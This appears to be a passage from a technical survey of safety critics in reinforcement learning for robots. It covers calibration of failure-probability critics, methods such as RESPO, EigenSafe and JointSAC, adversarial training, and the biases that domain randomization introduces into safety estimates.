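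*Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) proposes measuring a critic's optimism from all sources combined by finding the highest learned value among starting states from which the learned policy fails in simulation. If that value is 0.4, the engineer can treat only states with learned values above 0.4 as safe, though the true maximum is hard to find. To isolate maximization bias, one could train critics with single and double estimators on a system small enough to solve exactly, then compare how far each exceeds the exact value.

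## Experiments with probability critics and trained adversaries

Counting violations after training does not test whether a critic estimates failure probability correctly. Suppose one critic scores every action with its true failure probability, and another uses the square of that probability, so it scores a 10 per cent risk as 1 per cent. Squaring probabilities keeps their order, so a controller that picks the action with the lowest score makes the same choices with either critic, and the robot crashes equally often.

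A critic is calibrated if its scores agree with the observed frequency of failure. Among runs that start from states scored at 0.1, one in ten should fail. To check this, an experimenter fixes the policy, the noise and the horizon, records the score at the start of each run, and compares groups of runs with similar scores. (A critic can pass this check and still be useless. If it gives every state the overall failure rate, it is calibrated but can't tell a controller which action to avoid.)

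Most experiments with probability critics and adversaries measure the trained policy, not the score.

| Study | What the safety critic learns | Source of randomness | What the tests measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ganai and colleagues (RESPO, 2023) | Discounted failure probability | Environment, policy or both | Reward and total cost |
| Jang and colleagues (EigenSafe) | Decay rate of survival, and the relative safety of actions | Random policy, varied starting states, a real robot arm | Steps before failure, success and safety rates |
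| *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* | Discounted lower bound on the probability of success | Slippery grid, noisy actions | Estimated against true probability, success rate, cost |
| Mestres and colleagues | Discounted cost whose limit implies a limit on failure | Random disturbances, friction and sensor errors | Share of episodes with a violation |
| Rao and colleagues | Safety value against an adversary | Trained adversary | Reward and cost |

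### Estimated against true probabilities

*Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* provides the clearest calibration check. It used FrozenLake, a small grid world where an agent crosses ice to a goal without falling into a hole. The ice is slippery in the standard version, so the agent often slides in a direction it did not choose. The critic estimates the probability of reaching the goal safely, and the grid is small enough to find the true probability for comparison.

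A discounted critic learns the average of γ^T, where T is the number of steps to the goal and failed runs count as zero. A second network learns a "compensation factor", which is the average of γ^T over successful runs only. The critic's value equals the compensation factor multiplied by the probability of success, so dividing the value by the factor removes the discount exactly. If the agent succeeds with probability 0.8 and always needs 100 steps to do so, then at γ = 0.99 the critic's value is 0.29, the compensation factor is 0.37, and their ratio is 0.8.

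In the experiment, the uncorrected estimates were too low, as the theory predicts, and the correction brought them much closer to the true probabilities. The paper shows this in a plot but gives no error figures. One weakness of the correction is that the compensation factor must itself be learned, using data from successful runs only. If the network in the example learned a factor of 0.30 instead of 0.37, the estimated probability of success would be 0.98.

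The check also used a different equation from the one that trained the paper's simulated robots. In the robots' equation, a failure counts as −1 instead of 0, on a scale where reaching the goal counts as 1. If the next step reaches the goal with probability 0.8 and fails with probability 0.2, the corrected score is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The paper calls this score a surrogate, not a certified bound. With exact values it would be a lower bound, because counting failures as −1 can only lower the score, but an error in the compensation factor can raise it above the true probability.

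The paper changed the equation because the plainer one gives the critic no signal until the agent reaches the goal. With equal training, the plainer equation produced much worse policies, even though it was better calibrated. A simulated one-legged hopper reached its goal in 32 per cent of runs with the plainer equation and 94 per cent with the changed one. For the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, the figures were 44 and 80 per cent.

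Jang and colleagues illustrated their theory on a grid too. At each step, the system moves in the intended direction with probability 0.6, and otherwise stays put or moves to one of the other three neighbouring cells, each with probability 0.1. They plotted the probability of survival from three starting cells on a logarithmic scale. The curves became parallel, with a slope set by the largest eigenvalue, just as survival from the aisle and the doorway of the warehouse eventually decays at the same rate. This confirms what the eigenvalue means, but a direct matrix calculation gives the eigenvalue on such a grid, so the example doesn't test how accurately a neural network learns it.

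### What RESPO's probability critic contributes

RESPO, the method that Ganai and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses an estimated failure probability p as a weight in training. Where p is low, the policy mainly pursues reward while avoiding violations. Where p is high, it mainly tries to reduce violations. In each state it maximizes

(1 − p)(reward − λ × cost) − p × cost,

where reward and cost are expected discounted sums, and λ is a penalty that the algorithm adjusts during training. Dividing by 1 − p shows that the cost has a weight of λ + p/(1 − p) relative to the reward. A p of 0.5 adds 1 to the penalty, a p of 0.9 adds 9, and at p = 1 the reward no longer matters.

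An error in p therefore changes the balance between reward and safety. At γ = 0.99, a discounted critic scores a failure that is certain to happen in 100 steps at 0.37, which adds only 0.58 to the penalty, whereas the true probability of 1 would remove the reward. But λ also adapts and can partly offset the error, so a good final policy is weak evidence that p is accurate.

Ganai and colleagues compared RESPO with seven other safety methods and one method without constraints on six simulated tasks, in which the environment, the policy or both were random. Reachability-constrained reinforcement learning is the most relevant comparison for the question of margins. Its critic learns the largest future violation, and its theory covers only deterministic systems. In a task where a robot had to reach certain buttons while avoiding moving obstacles and wrong buttons, that method earned slightly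 more reward than RESPO but had over three times as many violations. On the half-cheetah task, RESPO had no violations and the highest reward of any safety method.

RESPO changes reachability-constrained learning in two ways: it adds the weight p, and it replaces the largest violation with the discounted sum of violations. To separate the two changes, Ganai and colleagues added p to the older method but kept its largest-violation critic, and the total cost was still very high. They explain that removing smaller violations does not improve a policy's value under such a critic while the largest one remains. RESPO's lower cost may therefore be due more to the sum than to the probability.

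A second variant shows that p helps RESPO earn reward. With a cost limit of zero, PPO-Lagrangian, a standard method that penalizes cost, has essentially the same objective as RESPO with p = 0 everywhere. PPO-Lagrangian with this limit had few violations but earned almost no reward. RESPO updates λ in proportion to (1 − p) times the cost, so violations that even the safest policy would probably commit hardly raise the penalty. Without p, these violations keep raising the penalty until the policy no longer performs the task.

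The convergence proof assumes that p learns more slowly than the policy but faster than λ. The experiments are consistent with this assumption, since the reward fell when Ganai and colleagues set p's learning rate above or below that range. The learning rate also affects which policy's failure probability p estimates. RESPO needs the failure probability of the safest policy, but if p learns too quickly, it tracks that of the current policy. A calibration check would have to specify which of the two policies to run.

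The main experiments make no such check. They report total cost, which doesn't show how many episodes had a violation.

### Learning the decay rate from data

EigenSafe uses recorded steps to learn the eigenvalue ρ and a score ψ for each state and action. Suppose a step leads from state s and action a to state s′, where the policy takes action a′. Training reduces the squared difference between ψ(s′, a′) and ρψ(s, a), with ψ(s′, a′) replaced by zero if the step ends in failure. A second loss term keeps the highest score near 1, since otherwise a network could eliminate the difference by scoring everything zero.

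The equation has other unwanted solutions. In the warehouse, the eigenvalue 0.94 and its list (1, −2) satisfy it, as do 0.99 and (2, 1). Jang and colleagues base their method on power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a list by the matrix and rescales it. Starting from (1, 1), the warehouse list is (1, 0.97) after one multiplication, about (1, 0.53) after fifty and (1, 0.502) after a hundred. The unwanted part shrinks by about 5 per cent per step relative to the rest, because 0.94/0.99 ≈ 0.95. Penalizing negative scores can also speed up learning, since every unwanted real solution is negative somewhere. Power iteration provably converges if the largest eigenvalue is separate from the others, but for neural networks the evidence of convergence is experimental.

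Jang and colleagues aim to train a policy that keeps the eigenvalue above a target ρ₀. The eigenvalue describes the whole system, so it can't be used directly to choose individual actions. They instead impose a local requirement that the average score after each step be at least ρ₀ times the score before it. If this holds for every state and action, the eigenvalue meets the target.

The EigenSafe experiments used four simulated tasks, including one in which a four-legged robot had to run without dropping a ball from a plate on its back. The policy sampled its actions from a learned distribution, and in a lunar-landing task the starting states varied widely. The baselines were RESPO, EFPPO, which searches over a cost budget, and a standard algorithm without safety constraints. Each method had four training runs, with five test episodes in each of the last three evaluations. EigenSafe gave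 the best balance of reward and steps survived in all four tasks. However, each method had at most 60 test episodes per task, and even 60 episodes without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate of nearly 5 per cent.

The real robot arm had to pick up a bowl of almonds and pour them into a pan. Spilling almonds outside the pan or hitting anything counted as a failure. Jang and colleagues collected 150 successful demonstrations and 203 failed ones, and trained one network to imitate the actions and another to score them. At each step, the first network proposed 50 actions, the second ranked them, and the robot carried out the k-th ranked action. The researchers ran 20 trials for each setting.

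Higher-ranked actions generally led to more successful and safer trials, except for the very highest. The best choice was the tenth of the 50, which also did better than a network trained only on the successful demonstrations. Jang and colleagues attribute the poor result of the top action to proposals unlike anything in the data. The top action is also the one most exposed to maximization bias. (In one recorded trial, the scores also dropped when the robot gripped the bowl badly, well before the almonds spilled.)

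The arm experiment shows that the ranking was useful, but it can't show that the eigenvalue was right. The learned eigenvalue describes the behaviour in the data, where more than half of the demonstrations failed. If the team had kept fewer failed demonstrations, it would have been higher without any change in the robot. Choosing the tenth-ranked action also creates a new policy with its own decay rate. Checking an eigenvalue for that policy would require learning it from the filtered robot's own runs and comparing it with the rate at which those runs fail over time.

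### Permitted risk on noisy robots

When a method lets the designer state a required probability of success, experimenters can test it by varying that probability. If riskier behaviour earns more reward and the score is calibrated, the observed success rate should stay close to the required probability.

*Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* reports such a test on the simulated hopper, with 10 per cent Gaussian noise added to its actions. With a required probability of zero, the hopper barely moved, which kept the cost low but meant it rarely reached the goal. With requirements from 0.1 to 0.7, it reached the goal at a high rate and a moderate cost. From 0.8 upwards, the cost rose sharply while the success rate hardly improved. In the main experiments, the requirement was 0.5, but the hopper succeeded 94 per cent of the time. The requirement therefore worked more like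 a tuning parameter than a probability. According to the paper, one reason is that its updates keep raising the success score even in states that already meet the requirement.

The method had lower costs than five baselines, including a method that limits the CVaR of the total cost, a method designed for deterministic systems, and RESPO. The average cost on the noisy hopper was 43, compared with 73 for RESPO. Two other baselines had costs of 57 and 69, but often by staying safe without finishing the task. The paper doesn't state how many training runs produced these figures. The baselines' cost limits were also based on the costs that the paper's own method had achieved, which may have made some baselines too cautious.

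Mestres and colleagues trained a humanoid robot to walk, squat and crawl, and a small drone to avoid obstacles. Their simulator added random disturbances. It also varied friction and sensor errors for the humanoid, and thrust, drag and delays for the drone. They first tried to limit the failure probability directly, but learning tended to stall, possibly because the signal was too sparse. They then trained a critic to learn a discounted cost and limited that cost instead, which also limits the failure probability.

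They measured the share of episodes with at least one violation, which estimates the failure probability itself. Over five training runs, their method had far fewer such episodes than an unconstrained algorithm while learning to walk, and it reached a similar final reward. In the squatting task it was safer than PPO-Lagrangian, and both safer and better at the task than constrained policy optimization, another standard method. An ordinary algorithm with a penalty for unsafe states did about as well, but only when the penalty was the right size. The team then ran the policies on the real robots without further training, to demonstrate them rather than to measure the failure rate.

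The permitted failure probability was 10 per cent for the humanoid and 5 per cent for the drone. With the discount used, γ = 0.99, the theorem does not guarantee either figure over a full episode. Each humanoid episode lasts ten seconds, or 500 steps. The average of γ^(−t) over those steps is about 30, so the theorem's upper bound on the failure probability is 30 × 0.1 = 3, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. For the drone's 1,000 steps, the bound is above 100.

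Their theorem about safety during training also requires far more data than they used. For a network with 164,000 weights, roughly the number between the hidden layers of the squatting controller, an error tolerance of 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence requires more than 500 million simulated episodes per update if every gradient estimate is at most 1 in size. The training used 4,096 simulations in parallel. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't meet this condition and that the robots were safer than the theory guarantees. The low violation rates are therefore evidence about these particular policies, and the theorems don't explain them.

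Some methods use the estimated probability of failure directly to decide when to intervene, so their guarantees depend on its calibration. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) trains a backup policy to minimize the probability of ever failing. It avoids ordinary discounting and counts every failure equally, however late it comes. The task policy may act only if the estimated probability of failure, assuming the backup policy takes over afterwards, is below a small allowance for that step. The allowances for all steps add up to no more than the total permitted risk.

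The proof assumes that the program can check each allowance correctly. An allowance can be below two in a million per step, as in the earlier calculations for a ten-minute flight. Goodall and Belardinelli focus on finite tables, where estimates can converge to exact probabilities. If a neural network supplies the estimates, a few thousand safe test runs can't show whether it distinguishes a risk of one in a million from one in a hundred thousand.

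### Controllers trained against an adversary

In 2023, Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac introduced ISAACS, an influential method for training a controller and an adversary together. Rao and colleagues built on it in October 2026 with JointSAC, which also optimizes a task reward. JointSAC learns a safety value for the current controller and a joint value that combines safety with reward. The safety value acts as a cap in each update of the joint value, so a large reward can't give an unsafe action a high joint value.

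Rao and colleagues' theorems apply to systems with finitely many states, actions and disturbances. If learning settles near values that rank every safe action above every unsafe one, the resulting controller stays in the safe set with probability 1 against every sequence of disturbances, and earns as much reward as any safe controller can. The reward guarantee also requires the engineer to multiply the safety margin by a large constant, so that the cap never limits the reward of safe behaviour. If the largest reward per step is 1, γ is 0.99 and the lowest safety value among safe states is 0.1, the constant is about 1,000. Rao and colleagues warn that such a large constant can make training numerically unstable, so in practice they tune it by trial.

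The theorems also assume that any action that might leave the safe set gets a clearly negative score from the safety critic under at least one disturbance. Random dynamics can violate this assumption. One example is the reactor at margin 2 whose pump trips with probability 0.001, if the adversary can't change that probability. This critic averages over next states before it takes the minimum, so the action scores +2, the full current margin. The theorems therefore don't cover this system, although a worst-case guarantee should rule out rare failures like these.

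The experiments used neural networks instead of tables. Rao and colleagues used 11 simulated environments with walking, hopping and running robots and an inverted pendulum, each with an adversary that tried to cause violations or stop the robot from making progress. The baselines were a safety filter that intervenes only when necessary and three methods that limit expected cost. Rao and colleagues trained each method five times in each environment and tested each run on 300 episodes, for a total of 1,500 test episodes per method in each environment.

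JointSAC's mean cost rounded to zero in seven of the 11 environments and was highest on a hopper, at 0.03 ± 0.08. PPO-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 153 in one environment, with a standard deviation of 341 across training runs, as would happen if a single run had gone badly wrong. The safety filter's mean cost also rounded to zero in seven environments, and on the hopper it was lower than JointSAC's. JointSAC earned more reward than the filter in ten of the 11 environments, often two or three times as much. The results are therefore stronger evidence that learning task and safety together improves performance than that it improves safety.

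Because costs can't be negative, a figure of 0.03 ± 0.08 across five training runs is possible only if nearly all of the cost comes from one run. That run must have had a mean cost of about 0.17, while the other four were close to zero. If a failed episode costs 1, four of the controllers hardly ever failed, and the fifth failed about once in six episodes. An engineer deploys only one controller, so the average of 3 per cent is misleading because it doesn't match the failure rate of any of the five.

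The main limit, which Rao and colleagues acknowledge, is that neural approximation breaks the strict guarantee that the system stays in the safe set. The nonzero costs are consistent with this. The zero costs don't restore the guarantee, because they come from particular adversaries and starting states. They also don't test the safety score, which would require comparing it with the lowest margin that any allowed sequence of disturbances can cause. Oh and colleagues made this comparison approximately for a pendulum by computing the most harmful disturbances on a grid.

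### The comparison that is missing

None of these studies trained critics for all three readings of "safe" on the same noisy task, and the closest comparisons change several things at once. RESPO and reachability-constrained learning differ in how they add up violations as well as in their use of probability. EigenSafe, RESPO and EFPPO differ in how they train the policy. So when one method has fewer violations, we can't easily tell whether its critic estimates a more useful quantity, learns it more accurately, or just makes the policy more cautious.

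A suitable test system would be a point that accelerates along a line under random but bounded gusts. It has only two state variables, so a program can use a fine grid to compute the expected smallest margin, the safety probability over a fixed horizon and the worst-case margin. An experimenter could fix one fallback policy, then train a critic for each quantity and an ordinary discounted safety critic, all with the same network and number of simulated steps. Comparing each critic's scores with all three computed values would separate learning errors from differences in what the critics estimate. Each critic could then control a safety filter of the same design, with thresholds set so that all the filters intervene equally often. The failure rates would show which critic's score is best for deciding when to intervene.

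## Training across random simulators: averaging over unknown dynamics

The designer of a walking robot seldom knows the exact friction of the floor, the strength of the motors or the mass of the load. A common response is domain randomization, which is training across many simulators with randomly drawn physical parameters. Mestres and colleagues, for example, varied friction while training their humanoid. A safety critic trained this way averages over simulators as well as over noise, and the two averages mean different things.

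### Fixed parameters and noise at every step

Gusts change from second to second, but the friction of a warehouse floor stays much the same throughout a deployment. Domain randomization usually treats unknown parameters like the friction. As *Model-based controller assisted domain randomization for transient vibration suppression* (2025) describes it, the program draws the parameters at the start of each episode and keeps them fixed until the end. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) models this as a latent Markov decision process, in which each episode uses one randomly chosen simulator and the robot doesn't know which.

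Suppose a critic correctly estimates a failure probability of 0.1. If failures come from wind that varies independently from flight to flight, about ten in a hundred flights will fail in any warehouse. But if they occur because one floor in ten is too slippery, every trip fails in a slippery warehouse and none fails elsewhere, so no single warehouse has a failure rate of 0.1. In that case, 0.1 is an average over the simulators, and the engineer can lower it to 0.01 without making any real floor safer, by including one slippery simulator in a hundred instead of one in ten.

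Let ξ stand for the hidden parameters and V(s; ξ) for the value of a fixed policy in the simulator with those parameters. If the critic's only input is s and its targets come from complete episodes, it converges to

V(s) = sum over ξ of P(ξ | s) V(s; ξ),

where P(ξ | s) is the share of training visits to s that came from simulator ξ. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) gives a simpler formula, which weights each simulator by how often the program draws it. The two agree only if all simulators lead to s equally often. A robot that is already sliding is probably in a slippery simulator, and the weights P(ξ | s) take this into account.

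### How one-step targets mix simulators

Most critics train on one-step targets, which can introduce a further error. Suppose a robot has three levels of grip and falls when it has lost all three. In 10 per cent of the simulators it loses one level at every step, and in the rest it never loses any. Starting at level 3, it falls within three steps with probability 0.1. The critic's inputs are the grip level and the number of steps left, but not which simulator the robot is in.

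If the program draws each training state independently of the simulator, one recorded step in ten shows a loss of grip at every level. With one step left, the critic gives level 1 a failure probability of 0.1. With two steps left, level 2 gets 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. With three steps left, level 3 gets 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, which is a hundred times too low.

The error arises because the critic's estimate allows the simulator to change at every step. After the first loss of grip the simulator must be a slippery one, but the estimate for level 2 averages over all the simulators again. Over longer horizons the error reverses, and under the mixed model the chance of three losses within 30 steps is 59 per cent, although the true failure probability is still 10 per cent.

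The result also depends on where the training episodes start. If they all start at level 3, robots reach level 2 only in slippery simulators, so any robot at level 2 must be in one. A critic trained with the actual number of steps left then gets the correct 0.1. But if the program reuses every recorded step for every number of steps left, the critic gets 0.036, because only one in 28 of the steps recorded at level 3 comes from a slippery simulator. A slipping robot spends one step at that level, while a robot that keeps its grip spends three.

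Averaging the margin can hide the error from mixing. If the margin is the grip level, the expected smallest margin over three steps is 2.7 with or without mixing. If a fall counts as −10, the correct value is 1.7, but the mixed model gives 2.69.

*Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (Allen, Kirtland and colleagues, 2024) analyses this kind of error for critics that add up rewards. When the critic's inputs leave out part of the state, training on one-step targets gives the value of an "effective" model that averages over the hidden part at every step. Training on complete episodes gives an average of the true values. In the paper's maze example, a colour at the entrance shows which way to turn at a distant junction. In the effective model, going up at the junction succeeds half the time, but in the real maze it always succeeds after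 one colour and never after the other.

Longer targets reduce the error because each observed stretch comes from a single simulator. In the grip example with independent training states, where the parameter λ controls the averaging over target lengths, the estimate rises from 0.001 at λ = 0 to 0.030 at λ = 0.5 and 0.098 at λ = 0.99.

Allen and colleagues use the gap between two such estimates to test for missing information. They prove that the gap is zero when the inputs contain the full state, and almost always nonzero in a broad class of systems where they don't. Agents with memory that also learned to shrink the gap often performed significantly better than ordinary agents with memory, and never worse. An engineer could apply the same test to a critic that estimates failure probability. The test would be misleading for a critic that estimates the smallest margin, because its one-step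 and complete-episode targets can disagree even when the inputs contain the full state, as they do for the reactor that recovers.

Some methods mix simulators by design. *Soft-Robust Actor-Critic Policy-Gradient* (Derman, Mann and colleagues, 2018) assumes that each state has its own independent draw of the transition model, so only the average model appears in the value equation. In the grip example, that equation gives 0.001. The independence assumption makes a one-step recursion possible, but it suits a floor that varies from place to place better than a robot with one worn set of tyres.

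### Giving the critic the parameter or the history

The program has each simulator's parameters and can give them to the critic. Each target then depends on only one simulator. In the grip example, the critic learns a failure probability of 1 for slippery simulators and 0 for the others, and the engineer can average over simulators afterwards to get 0.1. *Flow-based Domain Randomization for Learning and Sequencing Robotic Skills* (2025) also supplies the parameters, to make value estimates more accurate and less variable.

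The real robot's parameters are unknown, so a monitor that uses such a critic must either estimate them or evaluate the critic for many possible values and take a weighted average of the results. The weights should change during the run. After one loss of grip, the robot is certainly on a slippery floor, so the earlier average of 0.1 no longer applies.

If such a critic takes a maximum over actions, its value is correct only for a controller that is also given the parameter. For any other controller, the value can be too high, as in the drone example, where the drone could lean after the gust was known. But unlike a gust, the parameter persists, so the robot may have time to estimate it.

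A critic can also take recent history as input. In the grip example, one step is enough to identify the simulator, so one-step targets then give the correct value of 0.1 at the start. The controller also needs memory to adapt. *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization* (2023) notes that a policy without access to the hidden parameters has limited ability to adjust to them, and the optimality guarantee in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* requires a policy with memory.

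When the policy has memory, the critic may need more than the parameter and the current state. Two robots in the same state on the same floor can act differently because their histories differ. *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2021) therefore gives its critic both the state and the history, which removes the bias that comes from using the state alone.

### Replacing the average with a tail or a minimum

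An engineer who cares about the worst floors can replace the average over simulators with CVaR or a minimum. The result depends on whether this is applied once over whole simulators or repeated at every step. The table shows the probability of failure within three steps in the grip example, again with training states drawn independently of the simulator.

| How the simulators are combined | Once, for whole simulators | Again at every step |
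|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Average over the worst fifth | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Worst simulator | 1 | 1 |

Half of the worst fifth of simulators are slippery, so the correct tail average is 0.5. The stepwise calculation selects the worst fifth again at each step and gets 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125.

The worst-simulator result is the same in both columns only because the same simulators are worst at every step. Suppose half the simulators have a slippery aisle and the other half a slippery doorway, and a robot with two levels of grip must cross both. It loses exactly one level in every simulator, so it never falls. A stepwise minimum uses the slippery aisle and then the slippery doorway, so it predicts a certain fall. A stepwise average predicts a fall with probability 0.25.

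*Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty* (2026) uses a stepwise minimum of this kind. It trains several models of the dynamics on recorded data and uses whichever gives the lowest one-step target. Where the data are sparse, the models tend to disagree, so the target becomes more pessimistic. Each model predicts a range of next states, and the method averages over that range, so unlike the worst-case recursion, it doesn't protect against the worst outcome within a model.

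### Two experiments on safety in changed simulators

Two related studies compared these choices on the same five simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and walking and running with a two-legged and a four-legged robot. Each episode had 1,000 steps, and a step cost 1 if it broke a limit on, for example, joint speed. The studies trained each method five times per task, then tested the policies with changes to the length of the pole, or to the length or density of the robot's torso. A policy passed a test if its average total cost was at most 100, so it could break the limit in a tenth of its steps on average and still pass.

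In *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Queeney and Benosman (2023) trained in a single simulator but altered the recorded steps when they computed the critic's targets. They made five copies of each step and, in each copy, randomly stretched or shrank the change in every state variable by up to 20 per cent. Their risk-averse average gives about 46 per cent of the weight to the copy with the worst target and 6 per cent to the one with the best, whereas an ordinary average would give each copy 20 per cent.

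In *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (2023), Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues replace the random changes with harmful ones. They consider every transition model within a set distance of the training simulator, measured by how far the predicted next states must move to turn one model into the other. They prove that finding the worst such model amounts to finding the most harmful shift of the observed next states. A small network learns these shifts, which average about 2 per cent. Only the critic's targets use them, so the robot never has to experience the harmful changes.

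All the methods used the same basic safe learning algorithm. Reward and cost are relative to that algorithm without any protection against changed dynamics.

| Method | Tests passed | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Domain randomization of the parameter that the tests changed | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Domain randomization of a different parameter | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
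| Random changes to recorded steps, plain average | 74% | 1.05 | 0.67 |
| Random changes to recorded steps, risk-averse average | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| Adversary that intervened in 5% of steps | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |
| Adversary that intervened in 10% of steps | 88% | 0.95 | 0.28 |
| Harmful changes to recorded steps | 87% | 1.06 | 0.34 |

Queeney and colleagues suggest that domain randomization passed fewer tests than their method because it optimizes average performance. This is plausible, since a policy with a cost of 20 in half the simulators and 180 in the other half meets an average limit of 100 but exceeds 100 in half of them. However, the domain randomization policies were trained only on the middle half of the parameter range used in the tests. Some of their failures may therefore come from parameter values outside the training range, and the 76 per cent figure doesn't separate these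 failures from those caused by averaging.

The two versions of Queeney and Benosman's method provide a cleaner comparison because they alter the recorded steps in the same way and differ only in the weights. Changing the weights raised the share of tests passed from 74 to 80 per cent. The methods that appear in both papers have identical scores, so the second paper probably reuses the earlier results rather than confirming them independently.

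These experiments have limited relevance to critics that estimate the smallest safety margin. The critics in the experiments sum costs, so they avoid a problem with the nested recursion, where a stretch of good behaviour can erase an earlier failure. The dynamics were also deterministic apart from the changed parameter. Both papers leave for future work the case where safety means staying out of a set of unsafe states.

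### Evidence from 2026

*Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* (Ovinnikov, Sutter and colleagues at the robot maker ANYbotics, 2026) used a safety critic to decide which terrains and random events a legged robot should practise more often. The critic learned 32 quantiles of a discounted sum of safety costs from one-step targets. Training then prioritised conditions where the average of the two worst quantiles was high.

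In simulation, the program succeeded in 93.1 per cent of episodes when it used the tail average and 90.4 per cent when it used the average of all 32 quantiles. The tail average did better in five of six training runs, but the gap varied so much between runs that Ovinnikov and colleagues don't attribute the improvement to the tail average alone. The critic ranked states well, and those in its highest-scoring tenth led to a collision within two seconds almost seven times as often as states in general.

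The team then tested policies from three training runs on a real four-legged robot that had to cross a step 25 centimetres high. The robot's lower leg collided in an average of 10.7 out of 100 crossings, compared with 29.0 for a method that chose terrain by learning progress. Foot scuffs, which the safety cost did not include, rose from 14.3 to 29.0. The curriculum also changes the meaning of the critic's score, because dangerous conditions become more common in training and so get more weight in any average over conditions that the critic cannot distinguish.

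Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, trained a critic to predict whether a simulated four-legged robot would stay upright for the next half-second. Each label recorded what happened over that period, so no label mixed outcomes from different simulators. A safety filter based on the critic kept the robot upright more often than domain randomization alone in tests with uneven ground, pushes or action noise. With domain randomization alone, the success rate fell sharply even when action noise was rare.

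Their filter computes a CVaR over the predictions of several networks, not over simulators. If one simulator in ten always ends in a fall and every network correctly learns an average risk of 0.1, this CVaR is also 0.1. It guards against disagreement between the networks, but not against encountering one of the simulators that always end in a fall. The training batches also contain a fixed share of failures, which can shift the predicted probabilities away from the true frequencies.

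*Taming the Adversary* (Lee and Lee, 2026) compared domain randomization with trained adversaries on two pendulum tasks, with 20 training runs per method. The randomized simulators varied the masses, while the adversaries pushed the pendulum. The figures for the easier task are below, and lower costs are better.

| Training method | Cost with the worst combination of masses | Cost under the strongest push |
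|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 19.4 | 28.8 |
| Domain randomization of the masses | 11.8 | 53.6 |
| Ordinary adversary | 21.9 | 28.5 |
| Lee and Lee's adversary | 16.7 | 34.1 |

Domain randomization did best against the kind of change it had trained on and worst against a kind it had not. On the harder task, a double pendulum, controllers trained against the new adversary had lower costs than those trained with randomization at every push strength and for eight of nine combinations of masses. The adversary is rewarded for causing high cost relative to the size of its pushes, so it gains less from pushing as hard as possible. None of these controllers had a safety critic, so the results concern the choice of training disturbances, not the meaning of a critic's score.

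### When randomization is the better choice

Domain randomization makes training simpler because it needs no second policy. Lee and Lee explain that an ordinary adversary can learn faster than the controller and produce disturbances so large that the controller stops improving. Randomization also tends to make a robot less cautious. In the table of eight methods, randomization earned the most reward, while training with an adversary that intervened in 10 per cent of steps earned less than training with no protection.

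Adversarial training can still work on complex robots. Wang and colleagues report that safety filters trained this way kept a four-legged robot upright while people pulled hard on it. In *Winning a Won Game* (2026), an adversary pushed a simulated four-legged robot with up to 30 newtons of force as it learned to jump a gap, partly to prepare it for differences between the simulator and the real world. An adversary can find harmful pushes that random draws would rarely produce, but like random draws, it is limited to the disturbances the engineer allows.

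The case for randomization is strongest when the engineer can measure the likely range of each parameter and the training range covers it. In the two related studies, varying the wrong parameter gave a pass rate of 55 per cent, barely higher than with no protection. *Shield-Loco* (2026) similarly states that learned safety filters for legged robots perform well within their training conditions but remain vulnerable outside them.

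A very wide range also causes problems. In *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments*, Lanier, McAleer and colleagues (2022) tested an agent in a small grid world, where it searched for a hidden goal from a platform surrounded by lava. The agent lost 1 point for each step of searching and 15 for falling into the lava. The goal could be on the platform or in the lava, and most of its possible positions were in the lava. Averaged over all positions, the best plan was to jump in at once, and an agent trained with domain randomization learned to do so. Training against an ordinary adversary gave the same result, because the adversary always put the goal in the lava.

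Lanier and colleagues instead penalize the adversary for choosing conditions under which no policy can reach a benchmark score. This gave the best worst-case results on the tasks that were possible. Impossible simulators also distort a safety critic's score. If every policy fails in a tenth of the simulators and the robot's state doesn't reveal which ones, the average safety probability can't exceed 0.9. A filter that requires 0.99 will then reject every state, including those that are safe on any floor the robot will actually meet.

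## What papers claim for their safety critics and what their methods support

A published safety claim depends on the assumed dynamics, the training equation and the test. Even when all three are sound, they may support only a weaker claim than the one published.

The survey by Ganai and colleagues classifies 14 main works by the disturbances they consider. Five consider an adversarial disturbance. The survey lists another five, including the 2019 work of Fisac and colleagues, as "None/Deterministic". The other four involve random dynamics, random environments or a mixture.

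In the same table, all six methods that include an adversary need a model of the dynamics, and none has published results with more than ten state variables. The results on the largest systems, which use lidar or camera input, come from methods that need no model, and five of those seven methods assume no noise.

The survey's abstract describes methods that learn good controllers "while maintaining safety guarantees". According to its limitations section, the values have a rigorous meaning only if the dynamics are deterministic or the disturbances have known bounds. To handle random noise, a method must learn an extra model or a disturbance policy, have direct access to some model, or restrict the cost to 0 or 1. Neural networks can also forget earlier learning, so a proof of eventual convergence doesn't guarantee safety after limited training.

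### Six recent papers

*Deep QP Safety Filter* (Kim and Kim, 2026) trains a filter for systems whose equations are unknown. Its critic learns the safety value and how quickly each action would change it. The filter then rules out actions that would make the value fall too fast and picks the remaining action closest to the task controller's proposal.

*Unifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues, 2026) revises the group's earlier paper on formalizing the relationship between the two. The revision replaces the smallest margin with a running cost that is zero outside a target set and negative inside it. When the target is the failure set, a negative value means the system cannot avoid failure.

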